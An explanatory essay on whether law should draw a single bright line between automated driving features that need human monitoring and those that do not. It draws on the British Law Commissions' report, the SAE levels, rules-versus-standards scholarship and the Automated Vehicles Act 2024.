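# Bright-line rules on when automated systems need human attention

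## Driving automation and the meaning of a bright-line rule

Two cars drive down the same motorway at the same speed. Both steer themselves, keep their distance from the traffic ahead and brake when it slows. They look alike from the driver's seat, but the person behind the wheel of the first car has to watch the road the whole time, while the person behind the wheel of the second may read.

*Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reform in Britain, sets out the legal consequences of this. Parliament enacted most of the scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In the first car, the person is an ordinary driver and is responsible if the car speeds or runs a red light, whatever the software was doing. In the second car, the person becomes a "user-in-charge", someone who is not driving while the self-driving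 feature is on but may have to take over. A user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives, from speeding up to dangerous driving, but is still responsible for duties such as arranging insurance and checking loads. A regulator takes up any bad driving with the company responsible for the feature. Anyone hurt in a crash gets compensation directly from the insurer without having to prove that somebody was at fault.

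The law could sort all automated systems into those a person must watch and those a person may ignore, with a sharp threshold between them. Regulators have to decide whether it should, and where to set the threshold. Cars are the main case, because the threshold determines who may look away from the road, who can face prosecution and who pays after a crash. Regulators face the same choice for remote operators of driverless taxis, doctors who use diagnostic software and officials who sign off automated decisions.

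### Rules and standards

A bright-line rule is a legal rule that is applied using a few clear facts specified in advance, leaving little to judgement. A standard is a legal test, such as "reasonable care", whose content courts work out case by case after the event. Motoring law uses both. The speed limit for a car on a British motorway is 70 miles per hour, so a court can tell whether a driver broke it from the car's speed alone. Careless driving is driving that falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, so the court has to consider the weather, the traffic and what the driver did.

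The speed limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it applies to cases outside its purpose, such as a driver who does 75 on an empty, dry road at dawn and endangers nobody. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses cases its purpose does cover, such as a driver who does 65 in thick fog. The offence of careless driving covers the driver in fog. Lawyers and economists have written extensively about when the certainty of a rule justifies these errors.

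The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported that people who answered the British consultation wanted a "clear bright line" between systems that require attention and systems that do not. Such a line would be clear to the person in the seat, who needs to know only whether an authorised feature is on, but much less clear to whoever authorises the feature. The definition that Parliament adopted in 2018 depends on whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely" without anyone needing to monitor it, and the commissions found both "safely" and "monitoring" difficult. The rule therefore still requires a judgement, but an official makes it once, before the feature reaches the road, instead of a court making it after each crash.

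### What driving consists of

Deciding who is driving requires a definition of driving. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which most people in the field call J3016. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, prepared the current edition with ISO, the international standards body.

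The central term in J3016 is the dynamic driving task, which covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, detecting and classifying objects, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and using the lights, horn and indicators. It does not include deciding where to go and when. It also excludes legal duties such as insuring the car or making sure that a child wears a seat belt, which is why the British user-in-charge keeps those duties.

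A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of this task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not count, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control does not count either, because it holds a speed without reacting to anything outside the car.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. It can be limited in almost any way, such as to motorways, daylight, speeds below 60 km/h, weather without snow, or a single town. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that works only on a military base, by day, at up to 25 miles per hour. A car can leave its domain simply because the motorway ends or it starts to snow. The boundary can also be unclear. SAE describes a motorway feature that needs visible lane markings.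 Where the markings have worn away for a short stretch, the feature uses a digital map or follows the car in front. When they disappear for longer, it alerts the person to take over.

### The six levels

J3016 is best known for its six levels, which divide the work between the person and the system.

| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who acts when the system fails or leaves its domain |
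| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stays ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, which has no limited domain to leave |

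Lawyers usually use "driver assistance" to mean Levels 1 and 2 together, while SAE uses it for Level 1 alone and calls the pair "driver support". At Level 2 a car may do all the steering and braking for an hour, but the person is still driving because they have to notice hazards, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. Some advanced Level 2 features now do most of the driving while the human's main job is to watch. This is called supervised driving.

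From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task within its domain and is called an automated driving system (ADS). Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system cannot continue. In SAE International's example, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the person in the driver's seat, who takes over and steers round the wreckage. After such an alert, a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds.

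A Level 4 vehicle that fails in a city centre switches on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons help without anyone on board having to act. It has then reached a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. A Level 3 feature may be able to do the same when, for example, there is an empty hard shoulder beside it, but it cannot guarantee it, and that guarantee is what distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3. Whether the law should draw its line there is disputed.

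In December 2021, Mercedes got the first approval under United Nations rules for what it calls conditionally automated driving, for use on congested stretches of German motorway. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis as its example of Level 4 and treats Level 5 as still very hard to achieve. A Level 5 system would work on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage. A Level 4 car can also do without a human if the whole trip stays inside its domain, as the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission pointed out, though people often suppose that only Level 5 can.

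### Features, not cars

Levels of driving automation describe features, not whole cars. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) lists talk of "a Level 3 car" among the common misconceptions. One car can have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. Another might also have a Level 4 feature that finds a parking space after everyone has got out. The level at any moment is that of whichever feature is switched on. A legal line based on these levels therefore separates parts of a journey rather than types of car, and the person in the driver's seat may cross it several times in one trip.

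A level also records the intention of the manufacturer, which assigns it. SAE acknowledges, in text quoted by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, that no complete set of tests could verify the level of a given feature. The level describes the role a person should play, even if they don't play it. Somebody who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. This matters little in a glossary, but it becomes a problem when a legislator borrows the definitions, because the maker of a very capable system could call it Level 2 and so leave the duty to watch the road with the customer.

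SAE International describes the levels in its J3016 document as "technical rather than legal", but legislators borrow them, and Fernández Llorca calls J3016 a de facto standard that more and more legal frameworks apply. The British reformers adopted much of the vocabulary but did not tie their test to any level. They wanted a public authority to check each feature and decide for itself whether it met the test.

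The current edition of J3016 dates from April 2021. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists its main changes as a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. A revision is under way. The project entry from DIN, the German standards body, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, says work on a successor to J3016's international counterpart began in August 2023. The British standards catalogue lists that counterpart, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review. A separate document for heavy vehicles, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), came out in April 2025 and covers those over 10,000 pounds.

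### Monitoring, receptivity and the transition demand

Monitoring means continuously watching the road, the vehicle or its driving in order to notice when to act. A driver who is monitoring can still glance at a road sign or the radio, since ordinary drivers look away briefly and still drive competently. Receptivity means being able to notice and answer an alert without monitoring. SAE International explains the difference with a fire alarm and a ringing telephone. Someone at a desk can hear the alarm and leave the building without having monitored the alarm beforehand. A driver using adaptive cruise control, however, must monitor both the road and the system, and must not wait for an alert.

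It is less obvious what should count as an alert. SAE includes some mechanical failures as well as warnings from the system. A person using a Level 3 feature should feel the car pull to one side and take over if a front tyre bursts, but need not notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought that expecting a response even to a burst tyre was too much when people have been told that they need not pay attention. They pointed out that fully attentive drivers often fail to deal with a blow-out. In their view, the user-in-charge has to respond only to a transition demand.

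A transition demand is a signal from the vehicle telling the person to take over driving within a set time. SAE's counterpart at Level 3 is the "request to intervene". The system gives the signal when it detects a fault or detects that it is about to leave its domain, and it keeps driving while the person looks up, works out what is happening and takes the wheel. If nobody takes over, the car has to handle the situation without a driver.

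The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission attached a condition to each stage. The signal must use vibration or something like it as well as sound and light, so that it reaches a deaf person who is not looking at the dashboard. The person must have enough time to regain awareness of the road. Reviews of the research suggested that ten seconds may be adequate, though the Commissions saw no clear evidence on this. If the person does nothing, the car must at least come to a controlled stop in its lane. Permitted distractions must also leave the person able to respond to the demand. A user-in-charge could watch a film on a built-in screen if the screen cuts out when the demand begins, but could not sleep, at least at first.

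Level 4 cars may give a similar signal, for instance when the motorway is about to end and the passenger might like to drive the rest of the way. The passenger is free to ignore it, in which case the car brings itself to a safe stop.

### Three answers

The simplest proposal draws a single line based on whether a person needs to monitor the driving. If a feature is safe with nobody watching, the person may look away and is not responsible for the driving; otherwise, the person is a driver in every respect. Britain takes this approach, which still allows transition demands because a person has to be receptive to respond to one but does not have to monitor the driving. Some engineers also prefer this simplicity. Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, report that the software company Zenseact sorts its functions into only two classes, supervised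 and unsupervised.

Others want a middle category for people who may look away but must still notice some things unprompted. SAE's Level 3 user, who is expected to notice a burst tyre, is an example. German law requires the user to respond to "obvious circumstances" and French law to emergency vehicles, so a user who is reading must still hear a siren. The two camps disagree about whether someone who has stopped watching can do this reliably.

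People who favor regulation by degree have a different complaint, that a single line does too little for drivers who still have to watch. Level 2 includes both a feature that holds a lane on the motorway and one that drives across a city under a person's supervision, and a law with a single threshold gives both drivers the same duty. Rules could instead get stricter as the car takes over more of the work, for example by checking the driver's attention more closely or limiting what the feature may do. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, whose scheme Warg and colleagues describe, would limit supervised automation to lane keeping and speed control on highways. He considers a car that makes its own turns at junctions too dangerous to leave to an ordinary driver's vigilance. A country could adopt limits like these and still draw a bright line based on whether a person must monitor the driving.

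## What sharp legal thresholds achieve and what they cost

American judges argued about a bright line for drivers' attention at level crossings long before cars could steer themselves. Nathan Goodman drove his truck towards a railway line in daylight, slowing from 10 or 12 miles per hour to 5 or 6. A building beside the track blocked his view until he was about twenty feet from the first rail, and a train travelling at least 60 miles per hour killed him. A jury sided with his widow, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), in an opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes.

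Holmes thought that a driver who could not otherwise be sure whether a train was near had to stop and get out of the vehicle, though stopping and looking would usually be enough. Juries normally decide whether somebody took due care, but Holmes wanted judges to settle this point permanently: "when the standard is clear it should be laid down once for all". (He used "standard" for what lawyers would now call a rule.) Drivers would know their duty in advance, and judges would not have to ask a new jury about every obstructed crossing.

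The duty Holmes set out lasted seven years, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934). John Pokora had stopped his truck at a crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where a row of box cars on the nearest track hid the main line. He looked, listened, heard no bell or whistle and drove on, and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts followed Holmes and ruled against Pokora without letting a jury decide. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Court, held that a jury should decide whether Pokora had been careless.

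Cardozo's objection was mostly practical. Drivers rarely got out to look, and getting out might not help. A train at 30 miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a driver could see an empty track, walk back to the truck and be on the rails when the train arrived. It might be safer to keep going with full attention. Pokora also had nowhere good to leave the truck. If he left it beside the box cars, somebody might shunt them into it. If he left it at the kerb, what he had seen would be out of date by the time he walked back.

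Cardozo still thought Goodman deserved to lose. Goodman had eighteen feet of clear view before the track, which at his speed gave him a little over two seconds, and he failed to look. Cardozo objected to the general duty, which had confused the federal courts and won only wavering support in the states. He urged particular caution about fixed duties with "no background of experience", because judges are then inventing a habit instead of enforcing one. The same problem applies to rules about looking away from the road in a self-driving car. Parliament defined self-driving in 2018, before British drivers had any such feature and could form habits in using it.

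### When a rule is worth writing

Holmes and Cardozo disagreed about a driver's duty at railroad crossings. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, offers a general way to choose between a rule and a standard by comparing their costs. A legislature or regulator pays once for the research and drafting behind a rule. Under a standard, somebody has to repeat much of that work in each new case. A rule therefore usually costs more to make than a standard but less to apply.

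One can write this as an inequality. Let F_r and F_s be the costs of making the rule and the standard, c_r and c_s the costs of applying each of them once, and n the number of times anyone applies the law. The rule costs F_r + n × c_r in total and the standard costs F_s + n × c_s. If the standard costs more per application, the rule is cheaper overall when

n > (F_r − F_s) / (c_s − c_r)

Suppose the rule costs £10 million to make and £1,000 per case to apply, while the standard costs £1 million to make and £10,000 per case to apply. The rule costs £9 million more to make but saves £9,000 per case, so it breaks even at 1,000 cases.

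Rules also make mistakes that a careful judge would avoid. If this rule gets an extra 2% of cases wrong and each mistake costs £100,000, the average cost of an application rises by £2,000. The saving then falls to £7,000, and the break-even point rises to about 1,286 cases.

| Number of cases | Standard | Rule | Rule with 2% extra errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | £6.0m | £10.5m | £11.5m |
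| 1,000 | £11.0m | £11.0m | £13.0m |
| 1,286 | £13.9m | £11.3m | £13.9m |
| 5,000 | £51.0m | £15.0m | £25.0m |

If the extra error rate reached 9%, the errors would use up the whole saving and no number of cases would justify the rule.

What counts as a case matters a lot, and Kaplow includes decisions by people working out how to act, as well as decisions by courts. A million cars making two trips a day would produce two million occasions a day on which somebody needs to know whether they may look away. A regulator that assesses twenty features a year would take fifty years to make 1,000 assessments. The costs per decision differ, since no driver spends £1,000 working out whether to read a newspaper. But given these numbers, a fixed rule still tends to be better for drivers, and a more open test for the regulator.

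Kaplow also expects people to follow the law more closely when they can easily find out how it applies to them. A driver who cannot tell what "reasonable care" requires in a half-automated car has to guess. If the driver guesses wrong and the car hits someone, a court can punish the driver afterwards, but that does not help the victim.

A standard can become easier to apply as courts decide cases and later courts follow those decisions, until it works much like a rule. Higher courts sometimes forbid lower courts from turning standards into rules this way. Coenen (2014) argues in *Rules Against Rulification* that the U.S. Supreme Court should do so only sparingly, because it learns how to refine its standards from how lower courts apply them. A drawback of developing rules for automated cars this way is that courts would mostly be learning from crashes.

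### What goes wrong at a threshold

Holmes's duty was over-inclusive because it covered crossings where getting out achieved nothing. It could have had exceptions, for example for bends where a driver could see no further on foot than from the cab. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is decided. Parliament, for example, writes a detailed tax code in advance. A legislature can therefore correct many of a rule's errors by making it more complicated, without leaving anything to the courts. But each exception gives the driver another fact to know and check at the crossing, and with enough exceptions the rule is no longer a bright line.

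If the law makes someone watch an automated driving feature that would have been safe unwatched, they lose an hour they could have spent reading, but if it lets them look away from a feature that needed watching, people may die. A regulator can make the deadly error rarer by demanding more evidence before approving a feature, but this wastes more hours. The £100,000 figure in the example above averages the losses from both errors, so it doesn't show this tradeoff.

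Rules also go out of date. The Illinois statute in Pokora's case required every locomotive to carry a steam whistle and a bell weighing at least thirty pounds, and the crew had to start sounding one of them at least eighty rods (a quarter of a mile) before the crossing. That distance gives thirty seconds' warning at 30 miles per hour, but only fifteen at 60, the speed of the train that killed Goodman. Later locomotives ran on diesel and had no steam for a whistle. A duty to give thirty seconds' warning with any loud device would have stayed useful for longer, although a train crew would have found it harder to apply than a fixed distance marked by a post beside the track.

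A law on automated driving can become outdated in the same way if it names a sensor, a top speed or one of SAE's levels. In Kaplow's terms, a rule costs more if it lasts only a short time. If changes in technology force a rewrite every five years, the 1,286 cases have to occur within those five years.

People also adjust to a threshold once they know where it is. If a duty applies to firms with fifty or more employees, a firm with forty-nine has a reason not to hire. A carmaker can keep a feature just below the point where the company would become responsible for the driving. A standard leaves less room for this because nobody knows exactly where a court would find fault.

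Weak enforcement counts against bright lines. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, find that when a state leaves a rule unenforced, people can tell fairly clearly how far they can break it. If police never stop anyone doing under 80, drivers soon treat a limit of 70 as a limit of 80. When a state leaves a standard unenforced, people are less sure what they can get away with, and some may comply for that reason. Rules on attention are likely to be hard to enforce, because an officer at the roadside can measure a car's speed but will find it much harder to tell whether the driver was watching the road ten minutes ago.

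### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Drivers and regulators could have different rules. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, works out what this would involve. The paper starts from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's observation that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are two laws, addressed to different people and requiring different acts. Dan-Cohen calls a law that guides the public a conduct rule and a law that guides officials a decision rule. One sentence in a statute often serves as both.

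To separate them, he imagines the public in one soundproof room and officials in another, so that lawmakers can send each group its own message. His main example is duress, a defence for people who commit crimes under threat. If the public knows about the defence, some people may give in to threats too easily, but if the law has no such defence, judges must punish people who did what almost anyone would have done. The soundproof rooms remove this dilemma because lawmakers can tell the public only that the act is a crime, and tell judges to excuse those who acted under duress.

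The separation between conduct rules and decision rules is imperfect in practice. People learn what courts do and change their behaviour accordingly, so a lenient decision rule can weaken the conduct rule it goes with. Dan-Cohen thinks the separation is still partly real, since some messages reach officials much more reliably than they reach the public, but he does not endorse using it. In an example from Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), judges announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, while excusing some ignorant defendants in technical language that only lawyers follow. One might be uneasy about this because it would be a kind of deception, even if it worked well.

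Automated driving needs both sets of rules, but not the deception. A regulator can publish its entire technical test, and drivers can ignore it as long as they know what the result means for them. A vehicle regulator also applies its decision rule before anyone has acted, whereas Dan-Cohen was writing about judges who decide whether to punish. Robinson's *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication* similarly contrasts directions to the public beforehand with guidance to prosecutors, juries and judges afterwards.

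The message to drivers has to be short, mainly because there are so many of them. If ten million drivers each spend one extra minute reading a more detailed rule, they spend about 167,000 hours in total, or roughly a hundred years of full-time work, which is enough for ten engineers to assess features for a decade. Engineers can also ask the manufacturer for test data, debate what "safe" means and change their minds, while a driver has a few seconds and no data, and may be distracted.

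One law can combine the two kinds of rule, as the British scheme broadly does. A regulator may examine how a feature copes with worn lane markings, sudden rain and stationary vehicles, but the examination ends in a yes-or-no decision. If the answer is yes, a dashboard light can show when the feature is on, and the driver may look away while the light is on.

This arrangement makes the driver depend on the regulator. If the regulator approves a feature it should have rejected, every driver who follows the simple rule makes the same mistake, and none of them is in a position to notice. A standard such as "reasonable care" leaves the judgement to many people, some of whom would have distrusted the car and kept watching.

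Fairness, as Dan-Cohen discusses it, limits how far the two messages can differ. He accepts that officials may be more lenient than the public has been led to expect, since few people complain that they were not punished. But if the law tells drivers that they may look away, a court that later convicts one of them for not looking defeats an expectation that the law itself created. So if the state wants the person in the driver's seat to notice certain things unprompted, the short message has to include them, which makes it longer.

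### Law as a focal point

A simple public rule can also affect behaviour without the threat of punishment. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, starts with two approaching drivers who each score 0 if they both keep left or both keep right, and −20 if they choose differently. Neither side is better, so the drivers cannot work out which to choose by reasoning alone. Suppose the government then announces that drivers should keep left, and everyone knows that it will not punish anyone who disobeys. Each driver now expects the others to keep left and does so out of self-interest. The announcement has created a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it.

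A surprisingly small cue can produce this effect. McAdams describes an experiment in which pairs of players won only if they picked the same one of three options. When the experimenters suggested an option, successful coordination rose from 40% to 98%. In another experiment, with groups of four, one randomly chosen player could tell the others what he might do, without being bound to do it. Coordination rose from 17.8% to 78.9%. McAdams admits that neither experiment was about law and that they support his theory only indirectly. He also thinks that sanctions still matter.

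Most situations involve more conflict than choosing which side of the road to drive on. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had people play a game in which each player wanted the other to back down but both did badly if neither did. Players tended to reach the outcome a message pointed to, even when a random device had chosen the message. A message from another participant worked better than one from the random device only if the experimenters had picked that participant on merit.

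Supervising an automated car is a bit like this game. The driver would prefer a car that needs no watching, the manufacturer would often prefer the driver to watch, and the worst result is that each relies on the other and nobody notices the stopped lorry. With a public line, both know whose job it is to watch, and police officers, insurers, hire companies and passengers can work from the same expectation. McAdams stresses publicity because a message creates a focal point only if people know that others have received it too. The meaning of one dashboard light might become common knowledge among drivers, but a forty-page technical standard is unlikely to.

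The analogy is weaker when a driver has no coordination problem to solve. Someone alone on an empty motorway at night may know that watching is their job and still want to look at their phone, and a focal point won't stop them. The legal scholar Eric Posner, reviewing McAdams's later book in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, recalls that earlier game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much, and the same worry applies here. The focal-point account gives a good reason to make the line public and simple, but much less reason to think that drivers responsible for watching will do so.

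### A separate instruction for every driver

Lawmakers have so far had to choose between a crude law that everybody understands and an accurate one that few people can apply. Casey and Niblett (2015) argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that technology will make this choice unnecessary. Lawmakers would set a general goal, such as a balance between safety and speed. Software would then predict which behaviour best serves that goal in each situation and send each person a specific instruction, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. A driver in thick fog might see a limit of 40 miles per hour, and a driver on an empty road at dawn might see 75. Each instruction would give the driver the certainty of a rule while taking account of circumstances as a standard does.

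A car could tell its driver to watch the road for the next two miles and then relax until the roadworks, so the law would not need permanent classes of driving feature. Somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, such as whether the driver may read when the predicted chance of a crash over the next two miles is one in a million.

Better legal search and prediction could also strengthen the case for standards. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, they should make it easier to tell in advance how a court would apply a standard, which removes much of the reason for preferring a rule. In the invented example from earlier, if software cut the cost of applying the standard from £10,000 to £2,000, the error-free rule would need 9,000 cases to break even instead of 1,000. The rule with 2% extra errors, which costs £3,000 per application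 once those errors are included, would never break even.

Other replies are about what law is for. Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The death of law?*, accept that personalised norms have some benefits, but only where they are consistent with the agency that the law owes to individuals. Endicott also replied on the Oxford Law Blogs to a book that calls for different rules for different people, arguing that if each of us had our own law, a political community would have no general law left, except perhaps a single norm giving force to the machine's commands. Hildebrandt (2023) concludes that law whose legal effect comes from computer output has no future in constitutional democracies, though software may still change how ordinary law works.

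These objections seem weaker for speed limits than for, say, criminal sentences. Drivers already obey traffic lights, whose instructions change from minute to minute, and few people feel that this reduces their agency. The practical objection is harder to answer. Busch (2020), in *Algorithmic Regulation and Imperfect Enforcement in the Personalized Economy*, warns that personalised law may be even harder to enforce than uniform rules. An officer who sees a driver reading at 60 miles per hour would have to find out what instructions the driver had received from the car at that moment. Other road users would not know what to expect of the driver either, so the law would lose much of its value as a focal point.

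Engineers are still working on the more basic job of getting ordinary traffic rules into vehicles reliably. ISO/TC 204's *METR overview* describes a series of international standards for doing this electronically. Satellite navigation often shows the speed limit today, but only as information. If it shows 50 where the roadside sign shows 30, the driver has to obey the sign.

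## The case for one line, drawn at the need to monitor

In 2022 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended a single threshold for automated vehicles, after publishing three consultation papers, receiving 404 written responses and holding more than 350 meetings. They wanted a regulator to decide, for each feature, whether the car is safe without anyone monitoring it.

### From a continuum to a yes or no

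Driving automation improves gradually, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission accept that a very good driver-assistance feature can look much like a self-driving one. Nothing in the engineering marks the point where the law should change, which at first seems to count against a sharp line.

They base the sharp line on the person's responsibility instead. Once a regulator has told people that they may read, it would be unfair to punish them for missing a stopped lorry while reading. A criminal court has to decide whether the person is responsible for what the car did, and it cannot find somebody partly guilty of running a red light. So responsibility has to pass from the person to somebody else at a definite point on the continuum, and the person has to know where that point is before picking up a book.

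The commissions support a single line with a claim about psychology, that "humans either pay attention or they do not". Taken literally, this is too strong, because an ordinary driver's attention drifts, and a user-in-charge who can hear an alarm is paying attention to something. But the argument works without that claim, as long as a criminal verdict has two possible outcomes and the person can tell in advance which one applies. The argument is weaker for compensation, because a civil court can divide the damages between two careless people.

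A legislator who accepts all this could still let people look away while requiring them to notice certain things without an alert, as some other countries do. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had "grave reservations" about lists of such things. They feared that lawmakers would list whatever the software could not handle, regardless of whether a distracted person could. If the list included floods, for example, a company whose cars failed to detect deep water could blame the customer for driving into it. Without the list, the company has to build a car that either copes with the water or detects that it cannot and hands over in time.

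The great majority of respondents to the consultation agreed that a user-in-charge should have to react only to a transition demand. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders agreed in principle, but pointed out that a small fire inside the car might not affect the driving system, and one would still expect the user to deal with it. The commissions replied that dealing with a fire is not part of driving, so the user should respond as any passenger would, without becoming responsible for the steering. They also accepted that a feature need not cope with events so unlikely that a regulator can ignore them, such as a plane landing on the motorway.

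The case for a single line is also commercial. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought the law must give companies "a clear commercial advantage" for making a car that is safe without monitoring. Suppose one company sells a car that drives well but needs watching, and another spends several more years removing the need to watch. If both may call their cars self-driving and both sets of customers read at the wheel, the second company has wasted its money. With a legal line, only the second company can sell a car that lets customers do other things while it drives.

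The commissions had no figures to support this prediction about companies. Companies also have a competing incentive to keep a feature just below the line.

### The recommended test

Under the recommended test, a regulator must be satisfied that a feature can drive safely and legally even if no individual is monitoring "the driving environment, the vehicle or the way that it drives". Such monitoring includes watching for hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, vehicle faults such as a failing brake, and mistakes by the software.

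Under SAE's Level 3, the system already does the first and last of these jobs, but the user is expected to notice an obvious mechanical failure. The British test is stricter than that, but less strict than Level 4 because the company may rely on somebody to answer a transition demand. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission therefore put their line between the two levels. They also doubted that the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 was sharp enough to use. Level 4 cars must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, but SAE's description of that condition includes stopping in the lane, which a Level 3 car may also do when it fails.

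To pass the test, a feature must be safe without anyone monitoring it. Suppose that software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and that an attentive driver catches 19 out of 20. With the driver watching, a mistake gets through once every 200,000 miles. If the regulator accepts one every 100,000 miles, the car is safe enough with a supervisor but ten times too dangerous without one. A company therefore cannot pass the test by citing the safety record of cars that people were watching.

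A transition demand is compatible with the test if it reaches the person, allows enough time, and leaves the car able to limit the danger if nobody responds.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked for a signal that people can feel, partly because one person in six has a hearing impairment. They are already allowed to drive, so a car that only beeped would exclude people who can drive an ordinary one.

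A United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems requires at least ten seconds' warning for a person to take over. Some respondents to the consultation doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more warning. The commissions declined to choose a number. They expected each company to justify its own, given the road and what the person might be doing, and expected the regulator to check that justification.

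A substantial minority of respondents wanted the car to be able to leave the traffic lane before stopping if nobody took over. The commissions disagreed. They thought this would demand more of software than of human drivers, since some British motorways use every lane for traffic and have no hard shoulder. They also worried that it would delay self-driving for too long. At a minimum, they expected a controlled stop in the lane with the hazard lights flashing.

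This seems to be the weakest part of the test, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is dangerous. Suppose a feature issues a transition demand every 100 miles and one person in a thousand fails to respond. A car then stops in its lane once every 100,000 miles, so a fleet that drives ten million miles a day has 100 such stops daily. The commissions wanted companies to disclose how often people are likely to miss the signal, and a regulator would need that figure before it could call the feature safe.

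### How the wording changed

Parliament first defined self-driving in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which deals with insurance. The Secretary of State had to list vehicles capable, "at least in some circumstances or situations, of safely driving themselves". The Act counted a vehicle as driving itself if no individual was controlling it and it did "not need to be monitored". The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought this definition was broadly correct. Their version specified what nobody should need to monitor and added that the car must drive legally.

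The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses different words. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

Whether the new phrase applies depends on why somebody is watching. A user-in-charge admiring the view and an engineer in the back seat taking notes on the braking both see the road, but neither is watching in order to take the controls. The word "immediate" narrows the phrase further, leaving room for staff elsewhere to give slower kinds of help.

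The 2024 definition also drops the word "need". Read alone, it has the odd result that a nervous person who watches the road with a foot over the brake would stop the car from travelling autonomously. This probably matters little. The test is about what the car can do, and immunity depends on whether an authorised feature is on, so nervous people who watch anyway keep their immunity. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), also bring back the idea of need, because they describe a car as not capable of travelling autonomously if somebody has to monitor it to keep it safe or legal.

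Section 1 omits the express ban that the commissions wanted on features that expect a person to respond to outside events, such as an approaching ambulance, without a transition demand. Somebody can hear a siren without monitoring anything, so the definition alone might allow such a feature. The immunity mostly solves this problem, because a user-in-charge who ignores the siren does not become liable for how the car drives.

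### Authorisation

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car is self-driving in law only if the Secretary of State has authorised it, individually or as one of a type, however good its software is. Each authorisation must identify the self-driving features, the places and circumstances in which they pass the test, and how a person switches them on and off. It takes effect when the Secretary of State enters it in a public register. If a feature is authorised only for motorways in daylight, the car still has a driver at night.

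Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or developer that put the vehicle forward. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. It is responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test, including after it goes on sale.

A traffic infraction, under the Act, occurs when the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver. A single infraction allows the Secretary of State to fine the company, order it to put things right, or restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation without the company's agreement. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted the regulator to concentrate on finding out what had happened and preventing it from happening again. Correcting the software can change how every car of that type drives, a wider effect than fining one motorist for speeding.

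Some features, such as one that drives an airport shuttle, need nobody on board who can take control. A licensed operator oversees those journeys.

### The immunity and its exceptions

The person in the seat becomes a user-in-charge when an authorised feature of the relevant kind is on and they are in a position to control the car but are not controlling it. Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", which includes the use of its lights and indicators.

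The immunity is necessary because many driving offences are strict, meaning a court can convict someone who was not at fault. A motorist who exceeds the speed limit is guilty even if they believed they were below it. Without the immunity, a court could convict someone of speeding because of software the government had told them they could ignore.

The exceptions mostly concern things that the person can control without watching the road. The user-in-charge is still liable for:

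- an offence that arises from where the car has stopped, if they choose to get out and leave it there
- an unpaid toll or road charge
- an offence by a car operating outside its authorised area or conditions because they tampered with it, or knew that somebody else had
- most offences after a transition demand has run out.

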